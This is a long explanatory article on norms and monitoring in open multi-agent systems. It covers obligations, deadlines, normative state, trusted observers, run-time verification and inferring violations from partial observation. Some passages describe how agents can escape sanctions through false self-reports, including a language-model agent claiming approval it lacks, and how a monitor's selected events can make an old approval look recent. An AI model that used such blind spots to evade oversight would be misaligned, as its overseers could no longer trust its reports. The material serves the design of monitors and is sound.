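# Norms for checking plans and monitoring behaviour in open multi-agent systems

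## What is a norm in an open multi-agent system?

A multi-agent system consists of several computer programs that act in a shared environment and affect one another. Each program, called an agent, chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. Examples include the bidding programs in an online auction and the scheduling programs of the firms in a supply chain. A norm is an explicit rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, and under what conditions. Researchers took the idea from law and social life, and since the early 1990s they have developed versions precise enough for a computer to apply.

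A monitor can check an agent's past actions against a norm, and the agent can check its own planned actions against it. Both need an exact account of when the norm applies, to whom, and what counts as breaking it.

### Open systems and why they need rules

An operator can get good behaviour by rewriting the agents' code in a closed system, such as a warehouse whose robots all come from one engineering team, but not in an open one. *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies* counts a system as open if outsiders do not know how its members work inside, the members need not share any measure of the common good, and nobody can predict their behaviour. Electronic marketplaces and negotiation protocols fit this description. Members may break the system's rules by accident or because they benefit from doing so. *Regulated MAS* adds that agents may come and go at will, and that each usually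 represents a person or firm responsible for the agent's actions.

An agent can have almost any internal design. One long-standing design is the BDI agent, short for beliefs, desires and intentions, which *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) traces to the computer scientists Rao and Georgeff. The agent stores beliefs about itself and its surroundings, some of which may be wrong. It has desires, also called goals, and commits to intentions to pursue them. It acts by using plans, which are recipes of actions that it expects to satisfy a desire. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) gives the general form of a plan in AgentSpeak, a language that Rao developed for such agents. A plan has a goal, some conditions (usually about the agent's beliefs) and a sequence of actions. For example,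 a courier agent might have a plan for the goal "parcel 7 is in its locker", with the condition "I believe the van is charged" and the actions "load, drive, unload". The agent considers the plan only while it has that goal, and can adopt it only if the condition holds. If several plans qualify, the AgentSpeak interpreter selects one.

The operator of an open delivery marketplace sees only a message in which the courier accepts a job and, some hours later, perhaps a scan at the locker. The next courier to join may run on a large language model or on a ten-line script. A rule such as "couriers must sincerely intend to deliver" would be useless here, because nobody could check it. People can check a rule such as "couriers must deliver within 24 hours" without examining the courier's program.

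In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh bases an account of governance on norms about interactions. The example is the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project in which laboratories, teachers and members of the public share buoys, underwater vehicles and data. No participant has authority over the others, so nobody can prescribe a decision-making strategy for each of them. The system can instead prescribe "rules of encounter", norms about how participants deal with one another. Singh leaves private behaviour that affects nobody else out of scope. Writing the rules this way also has an engineering advantage. The project expects nearly all of today's software to be obsolete within its lifetime, and rules about interactions can stay in force when the software is replaced.

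### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

An obligation requires an agent to do something or bring about a state of affairs, and a prohibition requires it not to. The two are similar enough that many formal models include only one of them, so that "you must not publish the data" becomes "you must see to it that the data stay unpublished".

The meaning of permission is less settled. In one common treatment, an agent cannot violate a permission, only use it or leave it unused. Singh's version, called authorization, is stricter. If an instrument's owner authorizes a colleague to use it between 7 and 9 p.m., then using it at 10 p.m. is a violation. A designer therefore has to decide whether an action that the rules do not mention is allowed because nobody forbade it, or forbidden because nobody allowed it.

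Permission also differs from physical ability and from what Artikis and colleagues call institutional power. Anyone near the table can bang a mallet on it, but doing so counts as closing the meeting only when the chairperson does it. An agent can also have the power to do something without having permission. In one of Singh's examples, a system administrator has the power to admit people to the project by creating their accounts, but must not do so without approval from the membership department. If the administrator goes ahead anyway, the act still succeeds and the new accounts work, though the project may later revoke them and punish the administrator.

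### The five parts of a norm

Oren, Panagiotidi and colleagues proposed a structure for norms in *Towards a Formalisation of Electronic Contracting Environments* (2008), and later work on monitoring adopted it. They wanted software to handle contracts between automated businesses, and represented each clause as a norm with five parts. The table shows these parts for the delivery marketplace's rule that a courier who accepts a parcel must deliver it within 24 hours.

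| Part | What it fixes | The delivery norm |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Obligation or permission | Obligation |
| Activation | What brings the norm into force | Courier C accepts parcel P at time T |
| Condition | What must hold for C to be in compliance | C has delivered P, or no more than 24 hours have passed since T |
| Expiration | What ends the norm | C has delivered P, or the sender has cancelled the job |
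| Target | Whom the norm binds | C |

The deadline is part of the condition. Until the 24 hours are up, the second half of the condition is true, so the courier has not violated the norm, whether or not the parcel has moved. Other formats list the deadline separately. The one in *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) has a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction, which is a penalty for a violation. Oren and colleagues have no separate entry for sanctions and instead write a second norm that comes into force when somebody violates the first, for example "a courier who has violated the delivery norm must pay a fine within two days".

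The norm as written in the table is abstract and binds nobody. When a courier accepts a parcel, the software creates an instance of the norm, which is a copy with the names and the time filled in. A courier who accepts 40 parcels acquires 40 instances and can comply with 39 while violating one. An instance stays in force until its expiration condition holds, even if the circumstances that activated it have changed.

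*Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, by Modgil, Oren and colleagues, models the life of a norm as a network of five states: abstract, activated, violated, not violated and expired. Suppose C accepts parcel 7 at 09:00 on Monday. The instance passes through "activated" straight to "not violated", because the 24 hours have only begun. If C delivers at 17:00, the instance expires from "not violated", which counts as fulfilment. If Tuesday 09:00 passes without a delivery, the condition fails and the instance moves to "violated".

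If the sender cancels at noon on Monday, the instance also expires from "not violated", so the record shows a fulfilled obligation although C delivered nothing. This is harmless if the record is used only to decide whom to punish, but misleading if the marketplace ranks couriers by obligations fulfilled. Singh's scheme has a separate operation, release, for when the party owed the duty ends it.

In the delivery norm, the duty survives its deadline, so a late courier still has to deliver. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, use everyday cases to show that a duty may or may not survive its deadline. A customer who misses the due date on an invoice still owes the money. A baker who misses the wedding need not bring the cake afterwards, because nobody has a use for it. To make the courier's duty lapse like the baker's,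 one adds "or more than 24 hours have passed since T" to the norm's expiration.

The order of checking then matters. One minute after the deadline, the condition fails and the expiration holds at the same time. If the software checked the expiration first, it would retire the instance while it was still in "not violated" and credit the courier with a delivery that never happened. Modgil and colleagues describe the same problem in an example about a traffic warden who leaves without issuing a ticket, and they require the monitor to test the condition before the expiration.

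### Why an obligation needs a deadline

Without the 24-hour deadline, the delivery norm would read "a courier who accepts a parcel must deliver it". If the parcel is still in the courier's depot on day 400, nothing observed so far rules out delivery on day 401. The same is true on every later day, so no monitor could ever report a violation.

*Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) defines violations of duties that come with the use of data, such as deleting a record within five years. An agent has violated an obligation at time t if the obligation applies, the log contains no record of the required action, and t is later than the deadline. An obligation without an end date gets the deadline ∞, so nobody can violate it.

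The argument covers only obligations to achieve something, where doing it once is enough. Governatori and colleagues contrast these with obligations to maintain something throughout a period, such as keeping a bank balance positive for 30 days after opening an account. A single overdrawn day violates that obligation, and the monitor can report it on that day. Prohibitions belong with this second group, and their end date establishes compliance rather than violation. One forbidden act breaks a prohibition, but a prohibition with no end date is never fulfilled, because the agent could still break it later. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) treats an unmet obligation as violated and an unbroken prohibition as fulfilled once the deadline passes.

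A deadline can be a clock time or an event, such as a wedding. It can also be any event after which the agent can no longer perform the action. For example, if the depot burns down with the parcel inside, a monitor that learns of the fire can decide the case early. If a rule has no deadline, as in "sellers must refund dissatisfied customers", sellers can ignore it indefinitely without violating it.

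### The normative state

A photograph of parcel 7 on the shelf in the courier's depot is not enough to tell whether the courier is in violation. That depends on what happened earlier and which rules those events triggered. The courier may have accepted the parcel ten hours ago and still be on time, or thirty hours ago and be late. The sender may have cancelled, or the courier may never have accepted the job and be storing the parcel as a favour.

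Software that applies norms therefore has to keep a second record beside its description of the environment. This record is the normative state: which norm instances are in force, and which of them agents have so far fulfilled or violated. Oren and colleagues store it as three sets, containing the instances whose condition holds, the instances whose condition fails, and the instances whose expiration holds. They compute each new normative state from the one before it and the facts at the new moment. With Nᵢ₋₁ for the instances in the previous state, Aᵢ for the instances that the current facts activate, and Xᵢ₋₁ for those that had already expired in the previous state, the instances to consider at step i are

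Pᵢ = (Nᵢ₋₁ ∪ Aᵢ) ∖ Xᵢ₋₁

Under this rule, the software keeps the old instances, adds the new ones and drops the expired ones. It then tests the condition and expiration of every instance in Pᵢ against the current facts and sorts the instances into the three sets. The next table shows the rule applied to parcel 7, together with the norm about fines.

| Moment | New fact | Delivery norm | Fine norm |
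|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:00 | C accepts the parcel | In force, not violated | No instance |
| Tue 09:01 | 24 hours have passed without delivery | Violated | In force, not violated |
| Tue 15:00 | C delivers | Condition holds again; expires | In force, not violated |
| Wed 10:00 | C pays the fine | Dropped | Condition holds; expires |
| Thu 09:00 | None | No instance | Dropped |

On Tuesday afternoon the delivery norm goes from violated back to not violated, and since it expires in that condition, it counts as fulfilled under the definitions. Oren and colleagues intend this result. In their example, a garage has seven days to repair a car, misses the deadline, pays a fine and then finishes the repair, which ends the violation. Contract penalties often depend on the length of a delay, so it helps to be able to date the end of a violation as well as its start. However, the last entry alone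 doesn't show that the delivery was late, so anyone who wants to know that has to keep the whole sequence. The software of Akaichi and colleagues is stricter and classes an obligation as violated if the action came after the deadline.

The update rule can also reactivate an expired norm if a programmer stores an event as a permanent fact. Suppose the system stores "C accepted parcel 7" this way. The rule drops the expired delivery norm on Wednesday, but the stored fact activates it again on Thursday, because the rule excludes only what expired one step earlier. Modgil and colleagues prevent this by refusing to create an instance whose expiration condition already holds.

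A system need not carry the normative state forward if it keeps a complete history. Akaichi and colleagues log every action with its time and compute the status of an obligation at time t afresh from the log up to t. No system can determine that status from the present state of the environment alone.

### Languages for writing norms

Programs need norms in a formal language, and the main candidates suit different jobs. The event calculus describes how events start and end facts over time. Artikis and colleagues value it because it is simple, flexible and efficient to run, which suits keeping a normative state up to date. C+ is a language for describing actions. Each C+ specification defines all the possible states and the transitions between them, so the language lends itself to proving properties of a rule set before anyone uses it. Normative programming languages let a designer program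 directly with obligations and permissions. *Norm-Oriented Programming Language for Electronic Institutions*, by García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, presents an early example, conceived as a kind of machine language for managing what each agent must and may do. Singh favours commitments, in which a debtor commits to a creditor to bring about one thing if another holds. Commitments suit peers without a central authority, because the debtor can hand a commitment on and the creditor can waive it. Temporal logics can express almost any pattern of behaviour over time. However, Alechina, Dastani and Logan, writing in the journal issue that Villata (2018) edited as *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the more a norm language can express, the more computation it takes to verify a system against it.

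Artikis and colleagues wrote the same rules in the event calculus and C+, so their work is useful for comparing the two. They call the result an executable specification because a program can run the rules and answer queries about them. It has four layers: what agents can physically do, what institutional powers they have, what they may and must do, and what sanctions follow. Their test case is a contract-net protocol, a standard procedure for awarding tasks. A cartographer agent calls for proposals to explore a region, explorer agents bid, the cartographer awards the job or rejects the bids, the winner reports its findings, and the cartographer pays. Each step has a time limit.

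### Two uses of the same norm

With the C+ version, a tool called the Causal Calculator can answer several kinds of query. A prediction query takes the initial powers, permissions, obligations and sanctions, along with a list of observed events, and returns those that hold now. A monitor can use it to find out who is in breach. A planning query uses the same rules to find a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a desired result. Artikis and colleagues suggest that agents could run such queries before or during operation to find plans that avoid conflicts. An agent would then be validating its own plan, which means testing it against the norms before carrying it out.

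Oren and colleagues likewise listed both uses among the requirements for their model. It had to let people determine whether a violation took place and, if possible, who was responsible, and it had to help agents decide what to do. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction between agents, which reason about whether to obey, and the governing framework, which works from outcomes it can observe.

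A monitor applies norms to reports about the past, while an agent testing a plan applies them to predictions and relies on its own beliefs about which norms bind it. Oren and colleagues assume that every norm-aware agent keeps its own copy of the normative state. These copies agree if every agent can observe everything, but they may differ if agents observe different things, so a contract may have to name the agent whose record is used to decide penalties.

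Existing systems often support only one of the two uses. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a judge monitors behaviour by reading the norms and a list of an agent's recent actions, then returning 1 for a clear violation and 0 otherwise. It is instructed to assume nothing about the wider context. It keeps no normative state, so it could miss an obligation that arose before the list begins. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents* describes JaCaMo, a platform for BDI agents that notifies an agent of a new obligation but offers no mechanism for reasoning about it, which leaves the agent's response up to its programmer.

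### Regimentation and regulation

Everything so far has assumed that agents can break norms. The alternative, which Jones and Sergot named regimentation in 1993, is to design the system so that violations cannot occur. Regulation leaves agents able to violate the norm and relies on their choosing not to. Noriega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank. Its software can regiment transactions by refusing any that would overdraw an account, but the bank has to regulate cheques because it cannot stop a customer from writing one for more money than the account holds. They add that a constraint agents cannot break is more like a law of physics than a norm.

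Regimentation can work in several ways. An automated auction can block a forbidden bid in transmission, or change the definition of a valid bid so that the forbidden one has no effect. Alechina, Dastani and Logan mention undoing an action's effects afterwards and building the norm into the agent's decision-making. The operator of an open system cannot rely on that last method, because other people write the agents.

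Artikis and colleagues judge that the opportunities for effective regimentation are usually very limited, and Singh's design illustrates one limit. The observatory's own computers block any action that a participant is not authorized to take, much as ordinary access control does. The project cannot block actions outside those computers, so a member who physically has a borrowed instrument can change its firmware, and a member who has downloaded a dataset can publish it on another website. Singh prohibits such actions and attaches a sanction to each prohibition, such as a poor rating or expulsion.

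Blocking every violation would not always be desirable, even if it were possible. Singh describes a scenario in which a researcher who has agreed not to publish unilaterally finds a severe algae bloom hidden beneath the surface of Chesapeake Bay and tells the press. This violates the norm, but the researcher is not punished because the violation protected public health. A regimented system would have prevented the disclosure. Someone must still establish that a violation took place before deciding whether to punish it, which is why Modgil and colleagues hold that a system that relies on sanctions must also monitor its agents.

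## How does a monitor decide that another agent has broken a norm?

A monitor in an open system has to decide whether an agent has broken a norm without seeing the agent's internal workings. The architecture that Modgil and colleagues first published in 2009 therefore treats every agent as a black box, and it divides monitoring and enforcement among three roles. Observers report facts, such as "the bank received the money for order 12". A monitor compares those facts with the norms to determine which norms agents have fulfilled or violated. A manager then imposes sanctions based on the monitor's findings.

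Observers only state whether something is the case, so almost anything can be one, such as a bank, a website or a person. The monitor interprets their statements, and it can serve several contracts at once. It also reports when a norm comes into force, because the threat of a sanction can only influence an agent that knows the norm applies to it.

### Who should report the facts

Suppose a company buys goods from a supplier. One agent, the buyer, places the orders, and another, the financial department, pays for them. The monitor needs to know whether the department has paid.

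If a message from the department saying "we have paid" counted as payment, the department could send the message and keep the money, which Modgil and colleagues call sanction avoidance. If the supplier did the reporting, it could stay silent about money it had received and get the department wrongly punished, which they call sanction imposition. Either possibility would discourage honest agents from joining the system.

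The parties therefore have to agree in advance on what counts as payment, which here is money in the supplier's account, and on whom they trust to report it. The bank is a good choice because it can see the account and has no stake in the order. Recording the agreement also makes a sanction harder to contest later.

Trust in the observer can still be misplaced. Modgil and colleagues mention a trader on eBay who has to rely on reports from PayPal, which eBay owned at the time. They suggest placing the observer under its own norms, with sanctions for false reports. This helps, but someone then has to monitor the observer's compliance with those norms.

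The monitor in their prototype also assumes that an event has not happened unless an observer reports it. If the bank's connection fails on the due date, the monitor cannot tell a buyer who paid from one who did not.

Language-model agents also raise the problem of self-reporting. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) considers an agent that responds to computer incidents and needs approval before it changes anything. The language model's own statement that it has approval is not evidence that it does. A trusted validator must confirm the approval and link it to the specific incident, or the monitor could mistake approval for one task for approval for another. The same confusion would arise if a bank reported deposits without order numbers.

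### A small network for each norm

The monitor represents each norm as a transition network, a diagram of nodes joined by arrows. The norm is at one node at a time, and reported facts move it along the arrows. The 2009 version had three nodes in a row. The meaning of a move depends on whether the norm is an obligation or a prohibition.

| Node | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Norm not in force | Staying: the agent owes nothing. Leaving: the duty begins | Staying: the act is not yet forbidden. Leaving: the ban begins |
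| 2. Norm in force | Leaving: the agent has done its duty. Still here after the deadline: violation | Leaving: the agent has done the forbidden thing, a violation. Still here when the ban ends: compliance |
| 3. The act or state in the norm has come about | Fulfilled | Violated |

A row of three nodes suits duties that an agent performs once, but it is awkward for a rule such as "drive on the left", which a driver can break, obey and break again on one journey. The journal version has five nodes (abstract, activated, violated, not violated and expired), with arrows in both directions between "violated" and "not violated". It also rewrites prohibitions as obligations, so one kind of network covers both.

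Each arrow has a label listing the facts that must hold and the observer trusted to report each one. The monitor stores incoming messages and moves a norm across an arrow only when it has a message from the right observer for every fact on the label. If the bank is the observer listed for a payment, a payment notice from the supplier has no effect. The monitor also uses the labels to determine which observers to subscribe to, and the arrow the norm has just crossed gives a basic reason for the monitor's verdict.

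### The purchasing contract, day by day

In the 2009 version of the contract, the buyer has 7 days from notice that the goods are in stock to cancel or accept the order. If the buyer accepts, payment must reach the supplier's account within 3 days of acceptance. Under the journal version's simpler rule, acceptance and payment must both happen within 7 days of the notice.

Suppose the notice arrives on 1 June and each deadline runs to the end of its last day. The table gives the first day on which the monitor can declare a violation under each rule.

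| What happens | Payment due 3 days after acceptance | Payment due 7 days after notice |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts on 6 June (day 5), no payment arrives | 10 June | 9 June |
| Accepts on 8 June (day 7), no payment arrives | 12 June | 9 June |
| Neither accepts nor cancels | 9 June | 9 June |
| Cancels on 4 June | No violation | No violation |

Under the 2009 rule, a buyer who accepts on day 5 has until the end of 9 June to pay, and so is still in compliance on that day. A buyer who has neither accepted nor cancelled by then is already in violation, but never owes a payment, because the violation is the failure to choose.

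The monitor therefore cannot fix the date of a possible violation when the norm comes into force. It has to learn whether and when the buyer accepted. If it missed the acceptance on 6 June, it would wrongly declare a violation on 9 June. Under the journal rule, every deadline falls on the same day, but the monitor still needs reports of both acceptance and payment to confirm that the buyer complied.

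The supplier's bankruptcy releases the purchaser from the contract, so Modgil and colleagues make it one of the conditions that end the norm. Writing it as an exception in the activation condition would work less well, because the supplier might go bankrupt after the norm is in force, for example on day 3.

The monitor can give a misleading reason for a violation. In the journal version's network, two arrows lead from "not violated" to "violated", one labelled "no cancellation, no acceptance, time up" and the other "no cancellation, no payment, time up". If the buyer never responds, both labels are true, and the published algorithm stops at the first match it finds. The monitor could then cite the missing payment, which would point to the financial department, even though the buyer had never accepted an order for the department to pay for.

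### Overhearing messages and inspecting agents

The operator of a closed team can require every agent to report its internal state. Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, estimated how many messages this would take for a team of 11 agents that simulated the evacuation of civilians by helicopter. Regular reports at the necessary level of detail would have taken about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run. Reporting only when an agent began or ended a plan would have taken about 2,000. The agents exchanged only about 100 messages in their ordinary work. Four research groups had built the agents separately, and reporting would also have required changes to software already running at several laboratories.

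Kaminka and colleagues built a system called Overseer that monitored the 100 ordinary messages instead. It had the team's plans in advance and inferred what every agent was probably doing from each message and from the silences between messages. Its accuracy was comparable to that of human experts. But the method assumes that agents tell one another the truth, that they do not hide from the system, and that the system has their plans, none of which is guaranteed in an open marketplace.

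A norm monitor can also work from overheard messages. It needs less information from them than a system that reconstructs plans, because it only has to establish whether certain events took place. A message is more reliable evidence when sending it is itself the event. For example, an agent places an order with a forbidden supplier by sending a message, so a monitor that overhears the order has observed the violation. A message that says "the engine is repaired" is only a claim about an event in a workshop, and the claim may be false.

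### What the aerospace prototype demonstrated

Modgil and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated contract for repairing aircraft engines. A service site had 7 days to repair an engine after receiving an order from the engine's manufacturer. It was forbidden to buy parts from a supplier called Cmans and explicitly permitted to buy them from another, Loylands. An observer relayed the agents' messages to the monitor, and each simulated day lasted a minute.

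The monitor was run in four scenarios. When the service site sent a message on day 4 saying it had repaired the engine, the monitor reported the obligation as fulfilled. When no such message had arrived by day 8, it reported a violation. It also reported a violation when the site ordered a bearing from Cmans, and it recorded a use of the permission when the site ordered one from Loylands.

These outputs were correct for the messages supplied. However, in the scenario with the successful repair, the service site itself announced that the engine was ready, which is the weakness that trusted observers are supposed to remove. Modgil and colleagues call this an "unwise" choice of observation and point out that the site could have sent the message without doing the repair.

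A monitor can detect a violation without knowing why it happened, which a manager may want to know before punishing anyone. Meneguzzi, Modgil and colleagues studied this problem in *Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution*, using two further simulations of the same industry. In one, the service site ordered a part from a supplier that had promised to deliver it in time. The engine was still not ready on day 8, so the site was in violation. The monitor could report only what the contract's own norms covered, which was that the site had received a repair request, ordered a part and missed the deadline.

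To get a fuller account, the researchers added networks for events that the contract did not regulate, such as a supplier's bid or its delivery of a part. They wrote these as permissions, so nobody could violate them. The monitor then linked networks that responded to the same observation, forming a chain from the late engine back to the supplier's promise. A user who wanted more detail could add networks for the delivery company and run the simulation again.

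The other simulation exposed a fault in the contract. One permitted supplier could not deliver the part in time, the other had no stock, and the contract prohibited the site from using the only remaining supplier. The site therefore could not repair the engine in time without breaking the prohibition. The researchers suggested relaxing the prohibition when no other supplier is available.

In this kind of explanation, a shared observation shows that two norms responded to the same event, but a person still has to judge whether one failure caused the other. Users also have to guess in advance which unregulated events might matter. If they guess wrong, they can rerun a simulation but not a real repair.

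Both papers show that the design can run, but they give no figures for missed violations, false accusations, computing time or the number of norms a monitor can handle, and they describe no trial on a live contract. Meneguzzi and colleagues also assume that observers can see everything relevant. They note that the monitor handles each network independently, which should make it easy to spread the work over several computers, but they did not test this.

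### Run-time verification

Software engineers use a closely related method called run-time verification, in which a monitor watches a program run and checks its behaviour against a formal specification. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, contrasts it with model checking, which examines every possible run of a system before anyone uses it. Run-time verification can work from observed behaviour alone, whereas model checking needs an accurate model of the system, which nobody has for an open system that includes other people's agents.

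The monitor is again a small machine that changes state with each event. After every event, it outputs "true" if the specification will hold whatever happens next, "false" if the specification can no longer hold, and "?" if the outcome is still open.

Computer scientists call a prohibition with no end date a safety property, which a monitor can find broken but never fulfilled. An obligation to do something once, with no deadline, is a co-safety property, which a monitor can find fulfilled but never broken. Bollig also lists properties that a monitor can never settle either way, such as the requirement that something happen again and again forever. Adding a deadline to an obligation, as in "Pay by 9 June", makes it both a safety and a co-safety property, which guarantees a verdict.

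In run-time verification, a verdict of "true" or "false" is permanent, whereas a norm in the journal version's network can move from "violated" back to "not violated" because the network tracks whether the agent is complying now. If a driver strays to the right for a minute, the statement "this driver always keeps left" is permanently false, but the norm can return to "not violated" once the driver moves back to the left.

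### What to watch, who watches and how

In an open system, a monitor can observe only an agent's outward behaviour. It may receive this as reports of actions and states, or as raw data that other software has to interpret first. For instance, a museum camera supplies video frames, and a program has to infer from them that a visitor has touched a painting.

Modgil and colleagues describe a monitor agent that is separate from the agents it judges. A single central monitor is simple to build, but if it fails, all monitoring stops, and it may not see everything. *Runtime Verification of Interactions Using Automata* (2025) instead uses separate logs of the messages each component sent and received, and accepts them if they fit together into at least one permitted sequence. This gives the agents the benefit of the doubt when the order of events is unknown.

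How a monitor represents its rules affects the computing resources it needs. A single state machine that covers many temporal rules can grow exponentially with their size. Modgil and colleagues keep each network small by giving every norm its own, but this requires a new copy of the network for every instance of the norm.

Ferrando's software, AgenticRV, lets several monitors that use different methods watch the same language-model agent. In the incident example, one monitor checks that approval and a recent checkpoint (a saved copy of the system's state) precede any change. Another inspects the destination and content of the report the agent sends out. Each monitor receives only the events selected for it, and the selection can alter its verdict. For example, if approval must have come within the last six events, a monitor that does not receive routine diagnostic events will count too few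 events and can treat an old approval as recent.

Ferrando states exactly what the selected information must preserve. Let τ and τ′ be any two histories that could occur, let obs(τ) be what the monitor sees of τ, and let b(τ) be the correct answer about whether the rule holds. A monitor can always give the correct answer if and only if

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

In the purchasing contract, suppose the department pays for order 12 in history τ and for order 13 instead in history τ′. If the bank reports only "deposit received", the monitor cannot tell the two histories apart, although the department has met its obligation on order 12 only in τ. Improving the network would not help, because the bank's report leaves out the order number.

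## What can a monitor conclude when it sees only part of what happens?

If a monitor's observations fit both a history with a violation and one without, it can't tell whether a violation occurred. It can conclude that one did, even without observing the act, if every history that fits its observations contains a violation. Criado and Such turned this idea into two algorithms in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*.

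They give two reasons why a monitor might see only part of what happens. Observation costs money, so traffic authorities install speed cameras at only a few critical places. Some illegal acts also happen out of the monitor's reach, though it can observe their effects. For instance, the authorities may never see a black-market sale, but they can detect someone laundering the proceeds.

### Three robots and six offices

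In Criado and Such's example, three robots answer requests in six offices, a to f. To prevent collisions, a norm forbids a robot to move into an office if another robot is there when the move begins. Every robot moves at every time step. The monitor has cameras only in the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f.

| Robot | Start | First move | On camera? | Second move | On camera? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
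| 1 | a | to b | Yes | to c | Yes |
| 2 | d | to a | No | to e | No |
| 3 | e | to a | No | to b | Yes |

Robots 2 and 3 both break the norm on their first move, because robot 1 is still in office a when they set off. A monitor that judges only the moves on camera detects neither violation. (Robot 3's second move also breaks the norm as written, since robot 1 is in b when it begins, but a camera covers that corridor.)

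To do better, the monitor needs a description of each action's preconditions and effects. A robot can move from X to Y only if it is in X and a corridor joins the two, and afterwards it is in Y and no longer in X. The monitor also knows where the robots started.

The monitor first works out what is certain. A camera recorded robot 1's first move, so robot 1 must have been in b afterwards. In the next step a camera records robot 3 moving from a to b, so the monitor can infer, one step late, that robot 3's first move ended in a. It marks robot 2's position after the first step as unknown. The prototype of Modgil and colleagues, by contrast, treats unreported events as not having happened.

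Next, the monitor searches for every set of unseen moves that fits these facts. From d, the corridors lead to a and e. From e, they lead to a, d and f, but robot 3 ended up in a, which rules out the other two. Two sets remain:

S₁ = {robot 2 moves d → a, robot 3 moves e → a}

S₂ = {robot 2 moves d → e, robot 3 moves e → a}

The monitor then finds the moves that belong to every set. Here, R = S₁ ∩ S₂ contains only robot 3's move from e to a, so the monitor can treat this move as if a camera had recorded it. Robot 1 was in office a at the time, so robot 3 broke the norm. Criado and Such call this an identified violation, because the monitor can determine exactly what the robot did.

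Robot 2 made a different move in each set, so the monitor cannot tell where it went. But robot 1 was in a and robot 3 was in e, so the norm forbade both moves. The monitor can conclude that robot 2 broke the norm, but not which forbidden move it made. Criado and Such call this a discovered violation. It may be enough to suspend robot 2 or watch it more closely. If the penalty depends on the act, they suggest presuming the least serious violation that fits the evidence.

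Robot 3 could have moved lawfully to f, which was empty, but robot 2 had no lawful move, because both its exits led to occupied offices and the robots in this example cannot stand still. Criado and Such say that their method identifies violations but does not address responsibility. They add that a case like robot 2's may mean that the norm is badly designed, although an agent can also be to blame for getting into such a position. If the robots could wait, robot 2 might have stayed in d, so the monitor could not conclude that it had broken the norm.

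A monitor needs to know of only one act to conclude that an agent has fulfilled an obligation or violated a prohibition. To conclude that an agent has violated an obligation or respected a prohibition, it must rule out an act, which in this design requires knowing what every agent did in that step. Otherwise it returns "unknown".

### Exhaustive and approximate search

The exhaustive algorithm lists every consistent combination of unseen moves, and the list can grow quickly. Ten unseen robots with four exits each could produce 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million.

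The approximate algorithm lists each robot's possible moves separately, which gives 40 moves in the same case. When a robot has only one possible move left, the algorithm adds that move to the known facts and checks the other robots again, because the new fact may rule out some of their moves. In the worst case its running time grows in proportion to

|Ag|² × |D| × I

where |Ag| is the number of agents, |D| is the number of kinds of action, and I is the largest number of ways in which an agent can carry out one kind of action. The exhaustive algorithm's time grows exponentially.

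If the action descriptions are right, neither algorithm makes false accusations, but each can miss violations that the other finds. Suppose that moving a cabinet takes two robots, and robot 3 was too far away to help. The exhaustive search would discard every combination in which robot 2 moved the cabinet. The approximate search ignores what the other robots were doing, so it would keep that action on its list of what robot 2 might have done and might be unable to tell whether robot 2 violated a norm.

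The published exhaustive algorithm, however, uses only the moves that all combinations share, so it would find robot 3's violation but miss robot 2's, which the approximate algorithm finds. A programmer could fix this by also checking whether robot 2 breaks a norm in every combination.

### How many more violations reconstruction finds

Criado and Such tested the algorithms on simulated buildings with random corridors and cameras, where robots moved at random. For each test, they ran 100 simulations of 100 steps each. The large buildings had up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The exhaustive algorithm was too slow for these, so they compared all the methods in small buildings with at most 10 offices and 5 robots. The table shows the percentage of violations each method detected. For the approximate algorithm, the first number is for identified violations and the second is for discovered ones.

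| Corridors with cameras | Large: camera evidence only | Large: approximate | Small: camera evidence only | Small: exhaustive | Small: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 + 9 | 16 | 32 | 32 + 6 |
| 40% | 31 | 40 + 12 | 32 | 68 | 67 + 5 |
| 60% | 55 | 71 + 10 | 56 | 88 | 88 + 3 |
| 80% | 78 | 91 + 4 | 76 | 99 | 99 + 0 |

With cameras in 40% of the corridors, reconstruction roughly doubled the detection rate in small buildings and raised it from 31% to 52% in large ones. With no cameras, no method detected anything.

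The benefit depends heavily on how much choice of route the robots have. In large buildings with only as many corridors as offices, the approximate algorithm identified 98% of violations, compared with 51% from camera evidence alone. When corridors connected every pair of offices, it identified 56%, compared with 42% from camera evidence alone.

A second set of tests used 1,000 randomly generated worlds with many norms, including obligations. Some actions were possible only if another agent did something at the same time, which favoured the exhaustive algorithm. In worlds with at most five agents and a 40% chance of observing each action, the exhaustive algorithm detected 56% of violations, the approximate algorithm 45% and plain observation 32%. In worlds with up to 500 agents and two kinds of action, the approximate algorithm detected 98% of violations and plain observation 53%. With 128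 kinds of action, the approximate algorithm detected 39% and plain observation 31%.

The monitor in these worlds also always knew which agents were idle, and agents were idle only when they had no other action available. As a result, the approximate algorithm detected 44% of violations in the larger worlds even when it observed none of the other actions. Criado and Such argue that this knowledge is realistic for computer networks, where a monitor can often tell that a machine has sent data without being able to read the data. It would be less realistic for the office robots, since a monitor without a camera in a corridor has no obvious way to tell whether a robot has used that corridor.

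### Choosing what to observe on a budget

Reconstruction assumes a fixed set of sensors. In *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, Criado (2018) considers which sensors to install when the monitor lacks the resources for all of them.

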